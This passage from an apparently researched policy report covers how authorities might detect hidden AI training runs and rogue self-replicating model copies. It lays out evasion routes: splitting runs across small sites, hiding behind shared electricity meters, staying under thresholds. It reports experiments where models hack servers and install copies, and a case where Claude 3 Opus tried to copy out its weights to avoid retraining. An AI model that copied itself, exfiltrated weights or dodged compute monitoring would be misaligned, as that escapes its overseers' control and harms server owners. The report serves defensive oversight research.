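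Both results suggest that network traffic might not reveal a training run split between sites. Rahman finds that a site could take part in a run of more than 10^25 operations with less than 40 megabits per second of traffic, while the average US household connection can upload at 57 megabits per second. A provider could measure this traffic, but many innocent customers send as much.

The combined billing records would still be good evidence, because dividing a run does not reduce the chip-hours it needs, and in Rahman's simulations it increases them. Seferis and Fist's method can therefore still work even as communication techniques improve, provided it relies more on chip-hour totals and customer identities than on network traffic, but the providers have to share their records.

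Splitting a training run also makes the response slower. An ordinary run stops when its provider suspends it, but some newer methods let a run continue when individual sites drop out, so Rahman recommends that inspectors act against all the suspected sites together. A provider that closed one account on its own might barely slow the run, and would alert the developer.

### What it takes to leave the cloud

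A developer with enough money could avoid cloud providers by buying the chips. At Rahman's prices, an H100 costs about $50,000 with its server and networking, so 10,000 of them would cost roughly $500 million. At the speed used earlier, they would take about 290 days to complete 10^26 operations. Renting the same chip-hours would cost $139 million, but a buyer would still own the hardware afterwards.

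A developer willing to wait longer could use fewer chips. Parshall estimates that a single site with 2,048 H100s could finish such a run within two years, assuming faster, less precise arithmetic that roughly doubles each chip's speed. But a two-year run makes sense only if a treaty has slowed AI progress. Rahman calculates that, at today's pace, a run longer than about four and a half months would be outperformed by one that started later with better hardware and methods. Finishing in that time would take more than five times as many chips.

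A developer could instead rent in a country that does not require providers to check their customers, but there are few options for a large run. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that all of Europe's major publicly known AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single cluster that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. A developer who needed 100,000 connected chips would struggle to find them at an obscure foreign provider.

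### Satellites and sales records

An AI data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat. Koopmanschap and Barten explain in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the cooling equipment makes such a building recognisable from space. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. An automatic classifier for satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This is a single analysis of sites that nobody was trying to hide, so Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

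Sales records can help investigators find chips that satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips could be traced to the company that owned them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is enough for several large training runs, although the chips may well be scattered among many innocent owners.

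Heim and Egan note in GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that controls on physical chips apply only to the first sale, so a seller is less likely than a cloud provider to learn who ends up using the chips.

Smuggling cases suggest that investigators may need years to trace chips. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on preventing chip trafficking, describes charges that prosecutors in Los Angeles brought in August 2025 over exports of Nvidia GPUs to China, which had allegedly begun almost three years earlier, in October 2022. In October 2026, authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business over another alleged scheme, worth more than $300 million. Investigators reconstructed the routes from shipping and payment records months or years later. They may have had suspicions long before the charges, so three years is an upper limit on how long detection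 took in the first case. Even a much shorter delay would leave time for a 29-day training run.

### Electricity companies

Parshall calculates that a site with 16 H100s uses about 26 kilowatts around the clock, including cooling, which is as much as 20 American households use. Most businesses use far less at night. Of 796 larger buildings with published meter readings, only six used electricity as steadily as an AI site. A small site with its own meter would therefore be fairly easy to find if the electricity company looked.

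Electricity companies already look for smaller loads than this. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 2,800 kilowatt-hours a month, an average of 3.8 kilowatts, to help them find cannabis growers. In the Russian region of Dagestan, finding an illegal cryptocurrency mine usually takes several weeks to several months, according to a press report that Parshall cites. In September 2021, China ordered officials to search electricity data for hidden mines, but Cambridge researchers estimated that the country still had about 22% of the world's Bitcoin mining power that month.

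An AI site could also share a meter with a factory or another large electricity user, making its consumption only a small part of the total. Parshall considers whether monitoring the power lines that supply whole neighbourhoods would reveal such sites. The United States has about 200,000 of these lines, and one false alarm a day on each would add up to six million a month.

He therefore calculates how many random inspections would be needed instead. A run of 10^26 operations might be split across 131 sites of 16 chips each, hidden among some 235,000 businesses large enough to conceal one. If inspectors visit 2.3% of those businesses over two years, each site has a 97.7% chance of escaping a visit. The chance that all 131 escape is 0.977^131, or about 5%. This would take roughly 2,650 visits a year, compared with the 30,000 or so that the US workplace-safety agency makes.

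By the same arithmetic, the inspectors would have an even chance of finding their first site within five to six months, by which time a two-year run would be less than a quarter complete. The calculation assumes they know the size of the hidden sites and recognise the chips on every visit. If they missed the chips on half their visits to the right building, they would need twice as many visits. A run of 10^25 operations would be much harder to find, because it needs only 13 sites. Catching it with the same probability would take about 24,000 visits a year.

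### Staff and the decision to cheat

With more sites, more people also know about them. Parshall expects a technician to visit each 16-chip site about once a year, so 131 sites would keep one or two people busy full-time. Electricians, internet suppliers and the staff of the host businesses might also notice something. Rahman recommends paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as the US financial regulator does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that intelligence services could look for unusual payments for chip rentals, interview researchers and run sting operations. None of these works measures how long such methods take. Although a dissatisfied employee might report a project in its first week, it is possible that nobody ever would.

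Inspectors do not have to find every hidden run if the risk discourages developers from starting one. Parshall borrows a simple rule from the theory of inspection games, in which an inspector decides how much to inspect and a developer decides whether to cheat. Cheating pays if

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

If the gain from a secret model equals the penalty, a 50% chance of being caught is enough to deter the developer. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance has to be 90%. Raising it from 90% to 95% takes only about a quarter more inspections, so a government can reasonably aim for the higher figure. However, these thresholds assume that the developer estimates the risk correctly and would actually suffer the penalty, which is doubtful for a government-backed project.

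### Jobs too small to need hiding

Someone fine-tuning a model on eight chips would not need to split the job or build a secret data centre. A day of this fine-tuning takes about 2.8 × 10^20 operations, roughly 3,600 times less than Seferis and Fist's limit for a single job. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method does not cover people who cheaply remove the safety training from a model whose weights are public.

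This job would fall below even the draft treaty's thresholds, which are the lowest of any proposal Rahman discusses. Eight H100s are half the number at which owners would have to register. With those chips, the developer would need 36 days to reach 10^22 operations, where training would start to be monitored, and about a year to reach 10^23, above which the treaty would ban fine-tuning. The electricity use would not attract attention either. By Parshall's figures, eight chips use about 310 kilowatt-hours in a day, a ninth of the monthly amount that made Sacramento's utility suspicious.

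Seferis and Fist also cite an estimate that improved training methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train now would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. Rahman estimates that a slightly smaller run, of 3.3 × 10^24, would need only seven hidden sites and $6.3 million of hardware.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models how such falling costs affect attempts to restrict dangerous AI. Each actor in the model compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find it worth acquiring, and their number exceeds what the authorities will tolerate by more. Governments could lower the thresholds to keep up, as Seferis and Fist recommend, but they would then have to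 watch many more customers and smaller sites, which are the hardest to recognise through providers, satellites and electricity companies.

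## Model copies running on outside machines

A fine-tuning job on eight chips usually ends within a day, but a finished model can run on the same chips for as long as somebody pays the bill or fails to notice the charges. A model that works as an agent may also be able to start copies on other machines, so if a provider is slow to notice the first copy, others could have many more to find.

### The rogue replication scenario

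In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), the research group METR describes a scenario in which a model's weights leave their owner's control. Copies of the model then obtain money and machines to run more copies, and evade attempts to shut them down. Barnett cites this analysis in *The Closing Window* (2026) when he warns that stopping models that spread by themselves could be extraordinarily difficult.

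Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but only a few to run. A government that wanted to contain a dangerous finished model would therefore have to watch even small clusters. Proving that every copy was gone would also be hard, because the weights of the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) lists several ways an agent could add others, which do not have to be exact copies of it. The agent could use stolen API keys to run more agents on a hosted model, install a freely available model on hacked machines, or copy its own weights to an outside server. As in other cases of LLMjacking, the host can cut off agents that depend on stolen keys, but it cannot control those on hacked machines or outside servers.

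Developers have given this scenario less weight in their safety policies since METR described it. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and removed it from the triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. Over the same period, models became much better at replicating themselves.

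### From separate steps to working copies

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published an early systematic test called RepliBench. Its 20 families of tasks cover obtaining resources, getting hold of weights, installing a model on new machines, and keeping it running. The institute found that models could rent cloud machines but struggled with identity checks and with setting up lasting copies.

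The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds 7% of the time will succeed at least once in ten attempts about half the time, if the attempts are independent. RepliBench also scored each skill separately, so a model could do well without completing the whole sequence. The institute later reported that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

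Air and colleagues, of Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence by telling each of ten models to break into a test server, install a model there and get it to answer requests. The *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B instead. The table shows six of the ten models.

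| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

OpenAI has since released more capable models, including GPT-6 Astra, so the best rates in the table are probably out of date. The refusals offered some protection, but they were inconsistent, and anyone with an open-weight model can remove its safety training by fine-tuning it.

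Most of the difficulty came after the break-in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs in which it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only 19%.

A copy can also copy itself to another machine. In one experiment, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to the United States, then Finland, then India, with each new copy attacking the next target. Nobody intervened after the first prompt, and the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. Chains like this would often fail. In separate tests of each link, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. Multiplying these rates gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing all three links with one attempt at each.

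The targets were also much easier to attack than most real servers. Each had a single simple flaw and no defences, stored the login the agent needed, and had GPUs large enough to run the model. The prompt told the agent which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think finding suitable targets would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, because only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have such GPUs. Their results are good evidence that models can install working copies, but much weaker evidence that they could keep finding suitable servers.

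The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes another laboratory test of a *worm*, which is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. This worm used AI to choose its attacks and ran on the computing power of the machines it took over. It completed a full attack about 37% of the time.

### Small models on household devices

A worm would have many more possible targets if it did not need powerful GPUs. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months from being able to spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens.

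In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) describes how researchers first tested whether a useful model could run on such hardware by splitting one with 26 billion weights across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran, at a speed that Saxton (2026) gives as 0.39 tokens a second in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. That is about 34,000 tokens a day, so a half-million-token task would take more than two weeks.

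A separate test began with a worm planted on one of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, reached all eight in four out of five trials. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. When these small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

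Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on the test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The test is very easy, though, because the simulated devices did not require a password. Anthropic's researchers call the results an upper bound and write that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, was harsher. Nolan reports that he objected that the researchers' own software had launched the models, the prompts explicitly told them to spread, and the targets were deliberately left open. Kurtzer thought the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate what its headline suggested. He is right that it did not show a small model spreading by itself across real devices. But the researchers had not claimed that it did, and many cheap devices do have poor security.

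### Would a model try?

A test in which researchers tell a model to copy itself measures ability, not inclination. According to Air and colleagues, the UK institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, but other researchers have provoked some. In one experiment, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster and were under operational pressure. In another, Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy its weights out in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the comparison group.

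These situations were artificial, so we can't infer from them how often a deployed model would try. That question matters less for open-weight models, because a person can instruct one to spread. Criminals already release worms, and they would not need a model that tries to spread without being told to. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes a security expert, Watkins, who also considers human attackers a more immediate worry than rogue AI systems roaming the internet. A cloud provider may find it hard at first to tell whether a person instructed the model to spread, since the same model would be using the same machines either way.

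### What a provider could notice

A copy is probably easiest to detect while a person or another copy is installing it. The new machine receives a very large file, its GPUs become busy, and the attacker may have scanned the network beforehand. The experts in Live Science argue that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would look suspicious. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) also says that the size of current large models makes their covert spread easy to detect, though this may change.

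Large transfers of model weights would be easier to notice on an office network than in an AI cloud. Air and colleagues measured transfers of about 119 gigabytes. Making one such copy an hour requires an average of about 260 megabits per second. An office network might rarely carry that much to a single machine, but AI companies routinely move files of this size. Qwen3.6-27B is also smaller, at about 54 gigabytes with two bytes per weight. In some runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer would, instead of copying them from the first machine.

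Once the copy is running, its inference looks like any other customer's. Its scale would not reveal it either, because one or two GPUs can be enough. Qwen3.6-27B needs a single GPU, which rents for $1–2 an hour, or at most $48 a day, according to Air and colleagues.

The provider would therefore depend mostly on signs that have little to do with AI. The copy's payment might fail, or its card might turn out to be stolen. Its identity documents might fail a check, if the provider runs one for such a small order. If the copy runs in a hijacked account, the owner may ask about the charges. A copy that earned enough money to pay its bills and used a willing person's identity would show none of these signs.

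A copy on a hacked server has a different weakness because it competes with the owner's work. Qwen3.6-27B's weights would fill about two thirds of an 80-gigabyte GPU's memory. If the owner started a job that needed the whole GPU, the job would fail, and somebody would probably look into it the same day. On an unused server, the copy could remain much longer.

Complaints from victims may be the best remaining source of evidence, because they can identify the machine an attack came from. But they arrive only after the attack has begun, and the provider still has to act on them. If part of a model were running on someone's TV box, no cloud provider would be involved, and the owner might notice only that the box had become slow.

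### Growth against removal

In most of the earlier cases, the provider had to stop one thief or one run in time. When copies can make more copies, finding most of them may not be enough. Suppose each copy starts an average of r new ones per day, and defenders find and stop d copies per day for each copy running. The number of copies grows if r is greater than d and shrinks if r is less than d. This is only an illustration, because no published source measures either rate for AI models outside the laboratory.

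At a constant removal rate, the average copy runs for 1/d days. That is its time to detection plus its time to response, so the timing test for copies becomes

r × (time to detection + time to response) < 1.

The number of copies falls only if each copy starts, on average, fewer than one successor before somebody stops it. The next table starts with 100 copies and assumes each one starts a new copy every two days, so r is 0.5. After ten days, the number of copies is 100 × e^(10 × (r − d)).

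| Average time until a copy is stopped | Copies after ten days |
|---|---|
| 1 day | fewer than 1 |
| 2 days | 100 |
| 4 days | about 1,200 |
| 14 days | about 7,300 |

The last row uses Mandiant's median time to discover ordinary break-ins as a rough guide. A small change in speed matters most near the point where growth turns into decline. Defenders who went from four days to one would turn rapid growth into rapid decline, but those who went from 14 days to four would still face growth.

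How quickly defenders must act depends on how fast the copies spread. Air and colleagues found that making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy made one attempt an hour and a third succeeded, r would be eight per day, and defenders would have to stop the average copy within three hours. This is close to a worst case because it assumes an endless supply of undefended GPU servers. Zhou and Freeman estimate that a worm on household devices would take days to double. If it doubled every three days without any removals, r would be about 0.23 per day. Defenders would then have a little over four days to stop the average copy, but nobody routinely monitors these devices.

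Growth could not continue at these rates forever. If each of the 7,300 copies in the table used eight accelerators, they would occupy about 58,000 accelerators and cost $2.8 million a day at the earlier price of $2 per accelerator-hour. At that scale, the copies would run out of money or poorly protected machines, and would be much easier to notice. A model that fits on one chip would reach the same limits later.

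### Why a larger group may grow when a small one shrinks

The calculation so far assumes each copy works alone. Crawley and Tanaka start with the same comparison and then let the agents cooperate. In each round of their model, the whole group jointly tries to gain access to more machines. If the attempt succeeds, each member adds an average of κ new agents. Whether or not it succeeds, the group loses a fraction μ of its members. The group therefore grows if its chance of success is greater than μ/κ. For example, if each member would add one agent after a success and the group loses a fifth of its members each round, it needs a success rate above 20% to grow.

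A larger group can explore more ways in, so its chance of success rises with its size. For a group of N agents, compared with a tested group of 16, the model gives

chance of success = 1 − (1 − chance for 16 agents) × (N/16)^(−β),

where β measures how much the agents gain from working together. In Crawley and Tanaka's main example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time and β is 0.035, which means that doubling the group reduces its chance of failure by only about 2.4%. Even this small benefit is enough to create a threshold at about 463 agents. A group below that size dies out and a larger one keeps growing, although the individual agents are equally capable.

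If the model is roughly right, a safety test on a few agents could be misleading. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI has used about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover teams of at most 16. The model also suggests that defenders do not have to remove every copy at once. If they get the group below the threshold, it should shrink even if the defenders do not become any faster.

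The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody knows whether any real group of agents is near such a threshold. Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy model and say that nobody has observed a takeoff of this kind. They also assume that the risk of removal stays the same as the group grows. A large group might attract more attention, which would make it easier to contain than the model predicts, or it might overwhelm the people who investigate each alert.

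### When copies run at several providers

A single provider can switch off the copies it finds on its own machines within minutes, but copies elsewhere can keep multiplying. Suppose 1,000 copies run at five providers, 200 at each, and their number doubles every three days. If one provider removes all 200 of its copies, the other 800 will grow back to 1,000 in about a day. If all five providers act together and remove 99% of the copies, the remaining ten will take about 20 days to reach 1,000 again.

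A joint operation would therefore give the defenders nearly three weeks to find out how the copies had been getting machines and block that route. If they failed, the copies would return, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Providers would find it difficult to act together, because each would first have to recognise the copies. OpenAI needed ten days to find the last running version of its research model, even on its own machines. If the copies ran an open-weight model, finding its weights on a customer's machine would not prove much, since any customer may download them. The weights of a stolen private model would be much stronger evidence, but the model's owner would have to help providers recognise them without revealing them.

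Providers would probably have more success if they shared the details that link accounts, such as payment cards, login addresses and the outside servers that the copies contact. For copies that spread within an hour, providers would have to share these details automatically or keep staff available at all times in several countries. They would also have to agree on how certain they must be before closing an account.

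Governments might need to know who was behind the copies before they could cooperate. In an exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played senior US officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out where the attack had come from, so they could decide how to deal with other countries. OpenAI and Hugging Face took a week to establish this in their own case, even though both were willing to talk. A government that suspected a rival might find it harder to ask that rival for information.

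### Last resorts

RAND has also examined what a government could do if copies had spread around the world and posed an immediate, catastrophic threat. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three measures that one country could in principle take quickly and alone: setting off a nuclear weapon high above the Earth to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, trying to shut down the global internet, or releasing a specialised AI system to fight the rogue one.

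None of the ways to stop model copies running on outside machines looks reliable. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) summarises the drawbacks RAND found, including enormous collateral damage and a risk of nuclear retaliation. The internet has no central switch, so shutting it down completely would be nearly impossible, and an attempt could devastate the economy. An AI system that hunted copies on other people's machines would presumably have to break into many of those machines, and its operators would need to be confident that they could stop it afterwards.

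An electromagnetic pulse would destroy some of the machines running the copies, but also many that hospitals, power companies and the defenders themselves depend on. It would not reach copies elsewhere. An internet shutdown would mainly prevent copies from starting new ones. Those already installed could keep running and spread again once the connection returned. During the shutdown, providers could not use the internet to find them or switch them off.
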